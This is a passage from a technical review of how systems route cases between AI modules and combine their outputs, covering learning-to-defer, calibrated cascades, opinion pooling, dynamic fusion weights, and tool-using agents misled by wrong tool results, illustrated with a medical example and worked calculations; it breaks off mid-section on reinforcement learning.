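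Adding experts can make either method worse. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated experts on dog breeds, each with its own speciality, so every new expert added knowledge to the pool. Yet when the pool grew from 4 to 20 experts, the error on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, rose from 45.8% to 66.6% for the one-vs-all system and from 42.7% to 48.0% for the softmax system. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which sums the experts' accuracies. In the softmax version, 20 experts who are each right 80% of the time shrink a class probability of 0.9 to 0.9/17, or about 0.05, so the right class hardly stands out from the others. Their remedy rewards only the most confident of the experts who were right, and it kept the error near 42% at every pool size.

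Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found that under this remedy a rare specialist may never get a case, because training lowers the scores of the other experts who were right. In their simulation, the remedy never chose the specialist on cases where other experts also had the right answer. They instead use a softmax for the classes alone and a separate yes-or-no model for each expert. This method chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

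The study's most relevant test for a system of AI modules used five ready-made models as experts to classify forest cover. An oracle, a hypothetical router that always picks a correct model when there is one, would have beaten the best single model by 9.8 points. The trained system reached 93.4% accuracy, against 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. But the system's own classifier was 94.1% accurate, so deferring to the experts slightly lowered accuracy.

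Much of this trouble comes from training the classifier and the router together. A hospital that buys finished modules can use what Mao calls the two-stage method, which keeps the classifier fixed and trains only the router.

### Doubt and gain

A module's low confidence indicates that it may be wrong, but not that another module would be right. The *doubt* is the chance that the current module is wrong, and the *gain* is how much switching modules would raise the chance of a right answer. The table gives invented results for 300 patients.

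| Type of case | Patients | Language model right | Image model right | Doubt about the language model | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear notes, clear scan | 100 | 90 | 94 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Vague notes, clear scan | 100 | 60 | 90 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Several lung diseases, blurred scan | 100 | 45 | 45 | 0.55 | 0 |

Suppose both modules fail on the same 55 patients in the last group, and the hospital can afford to use the image model on only 100 patients. If the router chooses patients by doubt, it picks the last group and gets 195 patients right in total, the same number as without the image model. If it chooses by gain, it picks the middle group and gets 225 right at the same cost.

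Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, expresses the difference as a formula. Suppose a cascade of two models escalates the cases with the lowest confidence scores. Its advantage in accuracy over escalating the same number of cases at random, averaged over all escalation rates, is

$$a_1(1-a_1)\bigl(\text{AUROC}_1 - \tfrac12\bigr) - a_2(1-a_2)\bigl(\text{AUROC}_2 - \tfrac12\bigr)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two models' accuracies. Both AUROCs concern the *first* model's score. $\text{AUROC}_1$ is for ranking the first model's answers, and $\text{AUROC}_2$ for ranking the second model's. With accuracies of 60% and 80% and an $\text{AUROC}_1$ of 0.9, the advantage is 8.0 points if $\text{AUROC}_2$ is 0.6, but only 3.2 points if it is also 0.9. In the second case, the score mostly measures how hard the question is for any model.

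Bouchard tested this with simulated scores that all had an $\text{AUROC}_1$ of 0.9. When the scores reflected only the current model's own errors, escalation beat random choice by 4.5 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 3.2 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When they mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models, escalation beat random choice by only 1.4 points on MMLU and did 1.8 points worse than random choice on SimpleQA.

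A designer can also train a score to predict gain, meaning how much better the next model would do than the current one. Bouchard used the same numerical summary of the question and answer to train a gain score and a doubt score, which predicts whether the current model was right. In cascades of two models, the gain score did better on four of five benchmarks. On programming problems, it improved on the best affordable single model by 7.3 points, compared with 4.7 for the doubt score. On MMLU, the two were nearly equal.

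### UCCI: a calibrated cascade

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) describes a cascade that routes queries by uncertainty. It turns photo searches into structured fields such as camera, lens and aperture. A model with 4 billion parameters answers first, and queries with uncertain answers go to a model with 12 billion.

The first step computes an uncertainty score from the answer's token margins. With $m_t$ as the margin at token $t$ of an answer of $T$ tokens, the score is

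$$u = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t$$

An answer of three tokens with margins of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 has a score of 0.3.

The second step uses isotonic regression to turn $u$ into an estimated probability of error, $\hat p$. This method fits a step-shaped curve that never falls as $u$ increases. Suppose four equal-sized groups of past queries, in order of increasing uncertainty, have error rates of 5%, 20%, 10% and 40%. The middle two rates are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, and the fitted rates are 5%, 15%, 15% and 40%.

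The third step uses separate validation queries to choose a threshold for $\hat p$. The system escalates every query whose $\hat p$ is above the threshold, so this step picks the one that escalates the fewest queries while still reaching a target accuracy.

Kotte proves that no other rule based on $u$ alone can reach the target at a lower cost, under three assumptions: the large model costs more, $\hat p$ is calibrated, and the large model has the same accuracy $\alpha$ whichever queries it receives. Escalating a query then changes the chance of a right answer by

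$$\alpha - (1 - \hat p) = \hat p - (1 - \alpha)$$

Every escalation costs the same, so the best plan is to escalate queries in order from the highest $\hat p$ and stop once the target is reached, which amounts to a threshold on $\hat p$. This result depends mainly on the assumption about the large model, which makes the gain equal to the doubt minus a constant, so gain and doubt rank the queries identically. The assumption fails badly in the table of 300 patients, where the image model is right on 94 patients in one group and 45 in another.

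It roughly held for the photo searches, where the large model's F1, an accuracy measure that combines missed and false entries, was 0.928 on the escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries. But the theorem covers only rules that use $u$. The large model improved F1 from 0.68 to 0.86 on lenses but only from 0.96 to 0.98 on focal lengths, so a router that also used the type of search term might do better.

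Kotte split 75,000 labelled queries into 22,500 for calibration, 15,000 for validation and 37,500 for testing. The small model alone reached an F1 of 0.847, short of the 0.91 target. With the small model's cost per query set at 1, the large model cost 3.02 and UCCI cost 2.08, which is 31% less than the large model. The calibration error fell from 0.12 to 0.03, but Kotte measured it on the same queries used to fit the curve, so it could be higher on new ones.

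The saving is also overstated. For an escalated query, Kotte's formula counts only the cost of the large model, but the small model has to run first to produce the score. The published costs imply that UCCI escalated 53% of the queries. The last two columns of the table show the results recalculated with the cost of both models included.

| Method, at an F1 of 0.91 | Published cost | Published saving | Cost with both models charged | Saving |
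|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCCI | 2.08 | 31% | 2.61 | 13% |
| Conformal prediction | 2.18 | 28% | 2.76 | 8% |
| Learned confidence threshold | 2.24 | 26% | 2.85 | 6% |
| Entropy threshold | 2.31 | 24% | 2.96 | 2% |
| Large model only | 3.02 | 0% | 3.02 | 0% |

### Does the calibration explain the saving?

UCCI still comes first in the corrected table, and Kotte credits the calibration, saying that it is more worth engineering than the threshold tuning. The results don't support this. An increasing calibration curve keeps the queries in the same order, so escalating every query with $\hat p$ above some value is the same as escalating every query with $u$ above some other value. *proxymate* (2026) proves more generally that a strictly increasing recalibration leaves the AUROC unchanged. The flat steps of isotonic regression create ties, which can shift the AUROC slightly, but they only reduce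 the number of thresholds the router can use.

So a threshold on the raw margin, tuned to the same target on the same validation queries, should do as well as UCCI, but Kotte's comparison doesn't include one. The entropy threshold uses a different score, and Kotte found that the token margin worked best of the three scores tried. The conformal method uses the same raw margin as UCCI, so it escalates queries in the same order. But it sets its threshold by a different criterion and escalates 58% of queries, compared with 53% for UCCI. The learned threshold was tuned to the same target as UCCI, so its higher cost suggests that it used a different score. UCCI's advantage therefore probably comes from a good score and a well-placed threshold.

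Recalibration changes decisions when a router compares scores from different sources. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) examined 239 pairs of scoring methods in which one method ranked better on every task. In 66 of them, pooling the tasks put the other method ahead. Recalibrating separately for each task removed all 66 reversals without changing the ranking within any task. A router that chooses between an image model and a language model makes this kind of pooled comparison.

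Recalibration can also reorder cases if the recalibrated score is allowed to fall as the raw score rises. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), which is mainly about controls for testing such scores, estimates success rates from similar past cases. This can recover a pattern in which cases of medium difficulty fail most often, but it only adds noise if the raw score already ranks the cases correctly. Finally, calibration makes the threshold interpretable, so a designer who knows the costs can calculate it from Chow's rule instead of searching for it, although UCCI still searches.

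### How many models should a cascade have?

A cascade usually needs only two models. Bouchard tested cascades built from eight language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, using nine different scores on five benchmarks. A search on half the questions chose the best models and thresholds for each budget, and the other half were used for testing. Cascades of two models beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points on average. Allowing three, four or five models did not improve results further in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points.

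Part of the reason is overfitting, since a longer cascade has more thresholds to fit. But when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, which removes that disadvantage, a third model still added at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five benchmarks. The quality of the confidence scores matters more. The real scores had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80. When Bouchard simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9 that reflected only each model's own errors, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. The improvement disappeared when the simulated scores also reflected difficulty shared across the models.

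All eight models answered from the same text, so they were likely to fail on the same questions. A module that reads CT scans uses information missing from the notes, so a third module of that kind could add more than a third language model did here.

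## How are the answers of several modules weighted and combined?

Weighting the answers of several modules keeps information that selecting a single module would discard. The combined figure depends heavily on the formula, and the right formula depends mostly on whether the modules used the same evidence.

### Three formulas

The *linear pool* is the same weighted sum as in a mixture of experts, here with $w_m$ as module $m$'s weight and $p_m$ as its probability of a clot:

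$$p = \sum_m w_m\, p_m$$

For the breathless patient, equal weights give (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.30)/3 = 0.60.

A designer may prefer to give confident modules more weight. The modules' confidences are 0.90, 0.60 and, for the graph's "no clot", 0.70. Weights in proportion to them give 0.63. The result hardly moves because confidence in a yes-or-no answer only runs from 0.5 to 1, so a module with no idea still counts half as much as one that is certain. (Using $p$ itself as the weight would be a mistake. It gives 0.70, because it favours whichever module reports a clot.)

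The *logarithmic pool* averages log-odds instead of probabilities:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_m w_m \log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m}$$

The odds for the three modules are 9, 1.5 and 0.43. With equal weights, the combined odds are the cube root of their product, which is 1.80, or a probability of 0.64.

The two pools differ most when one module is nearly certain. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of forecasts of 0.001 and 0.5, which the logarithmic pool combines to about 0.03. The linear pool gives 0.25. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the logarithmic pool typically does better on real data, perhaps because it responds more strongly to low probabilities. But this also makes it fragile. If a knowledge graph gave a clot zero probability because it had no recorded path, the pooled probability would also be zero, whatever the scan showed.

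The third formula *multiplies the odds*. Let $O_0$ be the odds of a clot before any module has examined the patient, and $O_m$ the odds according to module $m$. The ratio $O_m/O_0$ then measures how far that module's evidence has moved the odds, and the formula applies every such ratio in turn:

$$O = O_0 \prod_m \frac{O_m}{O_0}$$

With even prior odds, $O_0 = 1$, the combined odds are 9 × 1.5 × 0.43 = 5.8, or a probability of 0.85. A module that outputs 0.5 does not change this result, whereas in both pools it pulls the result towards 0.5.

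The result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the developers fitted all three modules on patients of whom 10% had a clot. The graph's 0.30 is then three times the base rate, so it is evidence *for* a clot, and the formula gives 0.998 instead of 0.85. A designer who multiplies odds therefore has to know the base rate among the patients each module was fitted on.

| Formula | Probability of a clot | What it assumes about the evidence |
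|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | Nothing; it is a compromise |
| Average weighted by confidence | 0.63 | Nothing, but it trusts the confidence scores |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.64 | All the modules had the same evidence |
| Multiplied odds, even prior | 0.85 | Each module had evidence of its own |

All four figures take the image model's 0.90 at face value, and all would fall if that score were too high.

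### Shared and separate evidence

The last column of the table mostly follows *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), a survey of how to merge several people's opinions. Suppose three experts all put an event at 0.9. If they studied the same file, the group should also say 0.9, because nobody has anything to add. If each found separate evidence that raised a much lower starting figure to 0.9, the group knows more than any member does, and its probability should be above 0.9. Multiplying odds can give a probability above the highest one it receives, but neither pool can.

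When modules share evidence, Dietrich and List favour the logarithmic pool because it gives the same answer whether new information arrives before or after pooling. Suppose a blood test that every module can take into account triples the odds of a clot. If the hospital pools first and then updates, the plain average goes from 0.60 to 0.82. If each module updates first, the average is 0.78. The logarithmic pool gives 0.84 in either order.

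They find no comparable argument for the linear pool. Its justification is procedural: it represents everyone's opinion fairly, but software modules have no claim to that. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that an average of differing forecasts is underconfident, so averaging calibrated scores does not give a calibrated result. Still, the linear pool is hard to beat when data are scarce. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that it often does better than more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit.

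### Counting the same evidence twice

The 0.85 for the breathless patient is correct only if the modules' evidence is separate, and in a hospital it rarely is. Suppose the language model gets the radiology report along with the notes, and the report only repeats the image model's finding. The language model correctly raises its odds from 1.5 to 13.5, a probability of 0.93. If the system then multiplies the three modules' odds, it gets 52, a probability of 0.98. The calculated chance that the patient has no clot drops from 15% to 2% without any new evidence, because the system has counted the scan twice, once through the image model and once through the language model.

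The knowledge graph overlaps with the language model in two ways. Its coded symptoms come from the same notes, and its links may come from textbooks that were also in the language model's training data, or directly from a language model, as with the GPT-4 links of Putri and colleagues. If a textbook used for both modules exaggerates how strongly a swollen leg points to a clot, both will repeat the error, and multiplying their outputs will count it twice.

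Double counting can also lower the result. If the graph and the language model both work from the notes, one can first merge their probabilities with the logarithmic pool, which gives 0.44, and then multiply the corresponding odds by the odds from the scan, which gives a probability of 0.88. Plain multiplication gives slightly less, 0.85, because the two readings of the notes together point away from a clot and it counts them as separate pieces of evidence.

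This two-step method works when the overlap is total within a group and absent between groups. For partial overlaps, Dietrich and List say that neither the logarithmic pool nor multiplication is justified. They mention a Bayesian alternative, which treats the experts' opinions as data and asks how probable that set of opinions would be if the event were true or false. They doubt that a committee could find or agree on such a model. But a hospital with enough confirmed cases can fit a simple version by logistic regression:

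$$\log O = b_0 + \sum_m b_m \log O_m$$

With $b_0 = 0$, setting every $b_m$ to 1/3 gives the equal-weight logarithmic pool, and setting every $b_m$ to 1 gives multiplication from an even prior. The fitted values usually fall in between, and modules that repeat each other's evidence share the weight. For three modules, the hospital has to estimate only four numbers, and it has to re-estimate them if someone changes which documents the language model reads.

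### When do changing weights beat fixed ones?

So far each module's weight has mostly been the same for every patient. Lowering the image model's weight when the scan is blurred seems better. In *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) worked out when weights set case by case have a better guarantee than fixed ones.

Their argument concerns the loss, a number that is small when a module gives the right answer a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. The standard loss functions are convex, which means that the loss of a blend is never more than the same blend of the separate losses:

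$$\text{loss of the blend} \;\le\; \sum_m w_m(x)\,\ell_m(x)$$

Here $w_m(x)$ is module $m$'s weight on case $x$ and $\ell_m(x)$ is its loss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so over all cases each term on the right comes to

$$\mathbb{E}[w_m \ell_m] = \mathbb{E}[w_m]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_m] + \text{Cov}(w_m, \ell_m)$$

A fixed weight never varies, so its covariance with anything is zero. If a changing weight has the same average as the fixed one, the first term is also the same, and only the covariance separates them. This gives two conditions for a guarantee at least as good as that of fixed weights. Each module's weights must average to its fixed weight, and they must not correlate positively with that module's loss. (The full theorem also replaces the expected losses with training errors plus allowances for model complexity and sample size, which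 are the same on both sides.)

Suppose half the scans are clear and half are blurred. The image model's loss is 0.1 on clear scans and 0.9 on blurred ones, and the language model's loss is 0.5 on both.

| Image model's weight | Limit on loss, clear scans | Limit on loss, blurred scans | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 if clear, 0.2 if blurred | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
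| 0.2 if clear, 0.8 if blurred | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The average weight is 0.5 in every row. In the second row the covariance is −0.12, which lowers the limit by 0.12. In the third row the covariance is +0.12, and the guarantee is worse than with fixed weights. A system that weights by confidence produces the third row's result if the image model is most confident on the scans it misreads. The Dresden model's false alarm over a chest drain is the kind of error that could cause this.

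In *Test-Time Dynamic Image Fusion*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2024) compared ways of weighting the sources in a system that merges pairs of pictures, such as an infrared and an ordinary photograph. Weights that fell as a source's loss rose did better than fixed weights, and reversed weights, which rose with the loss, did worse. The test measured picture quality, not decision accuracy, but the pattern matches the theory.

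However, the theorem compares upper limits on the loss, and a smaller upper limit doesn't prove a smaller loss. If two modules err in opposite directions, their errors partly cancel in a blend, and the actual loss is well below the limit. Weights that shift strongly towards one module lose some of that benefit. The comparison also covers only fixed weights with the same averages, and other fixed weights may perform better.

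To meet the second condition, Zhang, Wu and colleagues reduce a module's weight linearly as its estimated uncertainty rises. They also train the system to give less weight to inputs that stayed difficult throughout training. On recipes with photographs and text, the correlation between weight and loss had a magnitude of 0.50, compared with 0.39 for weights based on the highest class probability. They report only a mild correlation on two collections of indoor scenes.

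### Predictive Dynamic Fusion

Ideally, a module's weight would depend on its loss, but the loss on a new case can't be calculated without the right answer. *Predictive Dynamic Fusion* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a small network to predict $p_{\text{true}}$, the probability that each module assigns to the true class. The loss is $-\log p_{\text{true}}$, so a higher $p_{\text{true}}$ always means a lower loss. This probability is also easier to predict, because it lies between 0 and 1 while the loss has no upper limit. In a direct comparison on the recipes, weights from a predicted $p_{\text{true}}$ beat weights from a predicted loss at every noise level.

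The method turns the predictions into weights in four steps. Suppose it combines only the image model, with a predicted $p_{\text{true}}$ of 0.85, and the language model, with a predicted $p_{\text{true}}$ of 0.60.

1. Each module starts with its predicted $p_{\text{true}}$, here 0.85 and 0.60.
2. The method adds the *other* module's share of the total predicted loss. The predicted losses are 0.16 and 0.51, so the image model gains 0.76 and the language model 0.24. The totals are 1.61 and 0.84.
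3. It then marks down the module whose class probabilities are closer to uniform. The image model's 0.90 is 0.4 away from an even split and the language model's 0.60 is 0.1 away, so the language model keeps a quarter of its total, 0.21.
4. A softmax turns 1.61 and 0.21 into weights of 0.80 and 0.20.

The blended probability of a clot is 0.84, against 0.75 for a plain average of the two.

This design has two limitations in high-stakes use. The totals in step 2 must lie between 0 and 2, so with two modules no weight can exceed 0.88, and even a module whose input is pure noise keeps at least 12% of the weight. Step 3 also favours modules with extreme probabilities, whether or not they are right. If the image model is confidently wrong, only the predicted $p_{\text{true}}$ can lower its weight, and only if the predictor has learned to recognise such cases.

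Cao and colleagues justify step 2 with a new guarantee, under which a module's weight should also rise with the other modules' losses. This adds no requirement when the weights add up to one, because the covariances in their formula then sum to the same total as in the 2023 theorem. Their proof also assumes the real $p_{\text{true}}$, but the system has only a prediction of it. With the predicted value alone as the weight, more than half of 50 trained models met the covariance condition on clean data, and the later steps raised that share.

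The weights matter most when the modules disagree. On social-media posts with a photograph and text, the two modules sometimes classified the mood differently. In those cases, the method was right 77.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for fixed weights and 73.5% for the 2023 method. For recipes, the figures were 95.5%, 89.3% and 93.8%.

An independent rerun produced less favourable results. In *Dynamic Alignment and Calibration for Multimodal Learning*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested both methods against fixed-weight fusion while developing a competing method. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. For "heavy noise", they corrupted half of the inputs.

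| Data | Noise | Fixed weights | 2023 method | Predictive Dynamic Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes, NYU Depth V2 | None | 69.2 | 68.6 | 68.5 |
| Indoor scenes, NYU Depth V2 | Heavy | 48.7 | 49.0 | 48.6 |
| Indoor scenes, SUN RGB-D | None | 59.9 | 61.1 | 60.9 |
| Indoor scenes, SUN RGB-D | Heavy | 41.3 | 46.5 | 44.9 |
| Recipes, FOOD101 | None | 90.7 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| Recipes, FOOD101 | Heavy | 59.5 | 61.9 | 62.8 |

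On the first collection, neither method beat fixed weights by more than chance, although Cao and colleagues had reported a gain of 1.3 points on clean data from that collection. The mild correlations that Zhang, Wu and colleagues found on indoor scenes would explain the lack of improvement, but not the gains on SUN RGB-D. Xu, Guo and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poor basis for setting weights when the modules are about equally confident, because forcing the weights to reflect a small difference in confidence can suppress useful combinations.

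All these systems train their modules together on one dataset. A hospital that buys finished modules would have to train the predictor separately, on its own confirmed cases.

### Separate weights for each disease

A module can be good at detecting one finding and poor at detecting another in the same image. *CentaurMD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns separate weights for each disease when combining a doctor's judgement with an image model's. In one test, 22 radiologists read 4,375 chest X-rays for four findings, and a panel of three radiologists determined the correct answers.

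The doctor gives only a yes or no for each disease, without a confidence score. CentaurMD estimates one from a confusion matrix, a table of how often doctors recognised each disease in past cases and what they reported when they missed it. The radiologists' rate was 0.83 for airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lung) but only 0.42 for fractures. For each disease, a separate gate computes two weights from the image, and the system adjusts them using the confusion matrix. It then forms a linear pool:

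$$\hat y_i = w_{i,\text{doctor}}\; y_{i,\text{doctor}} + w_{i,\text{model}}\; y_{i,\text{model}}$$

Here $i$ is the disease, the doctor's $y$ is 0 or 1, and the model's $y$ is a probability. The system reports disease $i$ if $\hat y_i$ reaches a threshold, which it also sets separately for each disease.

Dietrich and List warn that using different weights for different events can produce probabilities that don't add up to one. This would be a problem if the diagnoses were competing, but here each disease is a separate yes-or-no question and a patient may have several.

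The next table shows the share of wrong labels. The Bayesian combination is an earlier method that also uses the doctor's past errors, but with fixed statistical assumptions.

| Data | Doctor alone | Image or signal model alone | Bayesian combination | CentaurMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 7.08% | 8.30% | 6.47% | 6.11% |
| Heart tracings | 0.67% | 0.93% | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Eye images, simulated doctors | 10.83% | 17.11% | 8.73% | 8.48% |

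CentaurMD made the fewest errors on all three datasets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report an average advantage of 39% over other combination methods, but some of those methods are weak. CentaurMD made 6% fewer errors than the Bayesian combination on the X-rays and 3% fewer on the eye images. It made 44% fewer on the heart tracings, but that collection has only 827 tracings with six labels each, so the difference is at most about six labels.

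The confusion matrix was essential. Without it, the combined error rate was 7.07% on the X-rays, almost the same as the doctor's, and 0.97% on the heart tracings, worse than either the doctor or the model alone.

The thresholds mattered even more. With a threshold of 0.5 for every disease, 82% of the X-ray labels were wrong, although the patients were ranked as well as before. The combined score therefore can't be a calibrated probability, and another component that used it as one would make serious errors.

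CentaurMD also chooses its thresholds to minimise the number of wrong labels, so a missed collapsed lung counts the same as a false alarm. On a measure that balances the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, it scored 0.72 on the X-rays and the doctors alone scored 0.66. A system that assigns each case to either the doctor or the model scored 0.89, despite getting more labels wrong.

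## What happens when a language model weighs the other modules' findings?

In many current systems, a language model calls the other modules, reads their results and writes the decision, without a weighting formula or a separate router. Developers usually call such a system an agent and its modules tools.

### The tool-calling loop

For the breathless patient, the loop could work as follows:

1. The language model receives the question, the doctors' notes and a short description of each tool.
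2. It writes a request in a fixed format, for example to run the image model on the CT scan.
3. An ordinary program recognises the request, runs the image model and adds the result, "clot, 0.90", to the language model's context, which is all the text and images it works from.
4. The language model continues from the longer context. It either requests another tool, which takes the loop back to step 3, or writes a final answer, which ends it.

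Unless the designers retrain the model, they can influence the weighting only through the wording of its instructions. *EATS* (2026) describes MedRAX, an agent for chest X-rays whose model is instructed to rely on its own visual reasoning, use tools as complementary evidence and critically assess their outputs. Instructions like these don't specify how much a tool's confidence of 0.90 should count against the model's own 0.60.

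### Implicit weights

When a language model combines the modules' findings, each finding still has a weight, but nobody sets it. The model computes each next token from everything in its context, so a finding's weight is how much it changes the probability of the answer. Measuring it requires running the model with and without the finding.

Suppose the language model gives a clot a probability of 0.60 from the notes alone and 0.85 after reading the image model's result. The result has raised the odds from 1.5 to 5.7, a factor of 3.8. Using the image model's full odds would have multiplied them by 9. In the logistic regression formula for combining modules, the factor of 3.8 corresponds to a weight of about 0.6 for the image model.

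Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured such shifts in three small open models. They added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions, or attributed the same opinion to a friend or a dog. As long as the option's original probability was between 0.1 and 0.9, its log-odds rose by about the same amount on average, whatever that probability was:

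$$\Delta = \alpha_{\text{source}} + \eta_{\text{question, option}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the source and $\eta$ is how easily the model moves towards that option on that question. The professor had the largest effect, while the friend and the dog had nearly equal effects.

Ideally, the shift would depend on how often the source is right. Suppose a source picks the right one of four options with probability $r$ and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of the option it names by $3r/(1-r)$. This factor is 27 for a source that is right 90% of the time, 1 for a source that guesses at random (25%), and 0 for a source that is always wrong. When Guo and colleagues put the source's accuracy in the prompt, two of the models moved towards the named option even at a stated accuracy of 25% or 0%.

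Larger models differ in how much they respond to a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma responded to it, especially at 90%, while GPT-5.4's choices were comparatively stable. Qwen3-32B followed misleading sources about equally often whether their stated reliability was 20%, 50% or 90%.

Implicit weights are not arbitrary, however. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested six models with a picture and a sentence that gave slightly different values for a quantity. In all six, the picture's weight rose with the weight an ideal observer would give it. But the picture's average weight ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across the models, against an ideal of 0.15 to 0.54, so some models hardly used the picture.

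### Evidence hijacking

Zhang, Catalano and colleagues studied what happens when the tools are wrong. Their main test screened 400 photographs of the back of the eye for glaucoma. Three general-purpose segmentation models each outlined the optic disc and cup. The system put each result on a "card" showing the outline over the photograph and the resulting cup-to-disc ratio. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model for text and images, then made the diagnosis by majority vote over eight sampled answers.

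Adding the three cards changed 178 of the 400 answers from right to wrong. Zhang, Catalano and colleagues call this evidence hijacking. They counted a card as wrong if its ratio was off by more than 0.10. The model's accuracy was 0.83 on eyes with no wrong cards, 0.61 with one, and below 0.5 with two or three. Every eye had three cards, so the amount of text and images can't explain the drop.

Yet balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of right answers among diseased and healthy eyes, barely changed, from 0.636 without cards to 0.627 with all of them. The cards must therefore also have corrected some answers. Suppose that 40 of the 400 eyes had glaucoma and that all 178 lost answers were for healthy eyes. The share of right answers among healthy eyes would fall by 49 points, but detecting 19 more of the 40 diseased eyes would raise the share among diseased eyes by 48 points and almost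 cancel the loss. The model probably went from rarely reporting glaucoma without the cards to reporting it much too often with them.

The study's remedy is a separate checker, which is the same Qwen model in a separate run. It receives the photograph and the cards but not the answering model's tentative answer, so it can't favour cards that agree with that answer. It compares each outline with the photograph and looks for contradictions between cards. Agreement alone is not enough, because tools can make the same mistake. The answering model then works from the photograph and the cards the checker admitted.

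This raised balanced accuracy to 0.730. The checker accepted 87% of the correct cards and 19% of the wrong ones for eyes with glaucoma, and 76% of the correct cards and 22% of the wrong ones for healthy eyes. When it was given only the cards, without the original photograph, it accepted more of the wrong ones, 27% for eyes with glaucoma and 31% for healthy eyes.

The separation seems to matter a lot. In a standard agent, the same model called the tools, judged their results and answered in one context. Its balanced accuracy was 0.544, compared with 0.636 for the model without tools.

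### Why an extra result can make an answer worse

A program computes the outline from the photograph, so the outline can't contain information about the disease that the photograph lacks. Shannon's information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and the outline could neither help nor harm such a reader. A real model can't extract everything from a photograph, so a correct outline can help it and a wrong one can mislead it.

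Zhang, Catalano and colleagues therefore measure *usable information*, which depends on the particular model that reads the evidence. For an input $x$ with right answer $y$, the usable information of a set of results $A$ is

$$v_x(A) = \log q(y \mid x, A) - \log q(y \mid x)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives the right answer. Suppose the breathless patient does have a clot, and the language model gives it a probability of 0.60 from the notes. A result that raises the probability to 0.90 has a usable information of +0.41 (with natural logarithms). One that lowers it to 0.30 has −0.69.

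A language model with fixed parameters can't ignore a result in its context, because whatever enters the context affects the answer. The result's usable information can therefore be negative on average, which wouldn't have to happen if the model could discard results that tend to mislead it. A checker can address this by keeping a result out of the context. Since it could also admit every result or none, the best possible checker provides at least as much usable information on average as either policy, though a real checker may not.

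### A fair comparison for a filter

A filter can improve answers simply by showing the model fewer results. To separate this effect from good selection, Zhang, Catalano and colleagues compare the checker with a random filter that admits the same number of cards for each case. If $I$ is average usable information, the checker's total gain over admitting everything splits into two parts:

$$I_{\text{checker}} - I_{\text{all}} = \underbrace{(I_{\text{random}} - I_{\text{all}})}_{\text{seeing less}} + \underbrace{(I_{\text{checker}} - I_{\text{random}})}_{\text{selecting better}}$$

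Suppose three cards have usable information of +0.41, −0.69 and 0, and the checker admits only the helpful one. Admitting one card at random would give about −0.10 on average, so the gain from selection is about 0.5. In general, this gain is approximately the number of cards times the covariance between a card's admission and its usable information. If a filter admits cards regardless of their content, that covariance is zero, and the filter can help only by showing fewer cards.

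The table gives the results for glaucoma, for pneumonia on 431 children's chest X-rays, and for three sets of medical exam questions where the tool results were retrieved passages.

| Results that the answering model sees | Glaucoma, balanced accuracy | Pneumonia, balanced accuracy | Exam questions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.676 | 65.0% |
| All | 0.627 | 0.821 | 72.3% |
| Random, as many as the checker admits | 0.637 | 0.803 | 71.8% |
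| Only those that the checker rejects | 0.659 | 0.579 | 69.7% |
| Only those that the checker admits | 0.730 | 0.837 | 72.9% |

On glaucoma, the random filter did no better than showing no cards, so nearly all of the checker's gain came from selection. On the other two tasks, most results were useful, and the checker was only 1.6 and 0.6 points better than admitting everything. A checker is therefore most useful when tools are often wrong. None of the three segmentation models was built for eyes, so a hospital with a good specialist tool would probably gain less from a checker than the glaucoma result suggests.

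### Learning which tool to follow

Developers can train the language model to weigh the results better instead of filtering them. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) describes this approach in TEA-CXA, an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The agent's two tools, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, are medical models that can each answer the whole question.

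The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For each question, the agent makes a group of attempts, and its instructions are to follow one tool at random when the two disagree. An attempt earns 1 point for the right answer, plus 0.1 for a correctly formatted tool request and 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer. Training then compares each attempt's reward $R$ with the rest of its group:

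$$\text{advantage} = \frac{R - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

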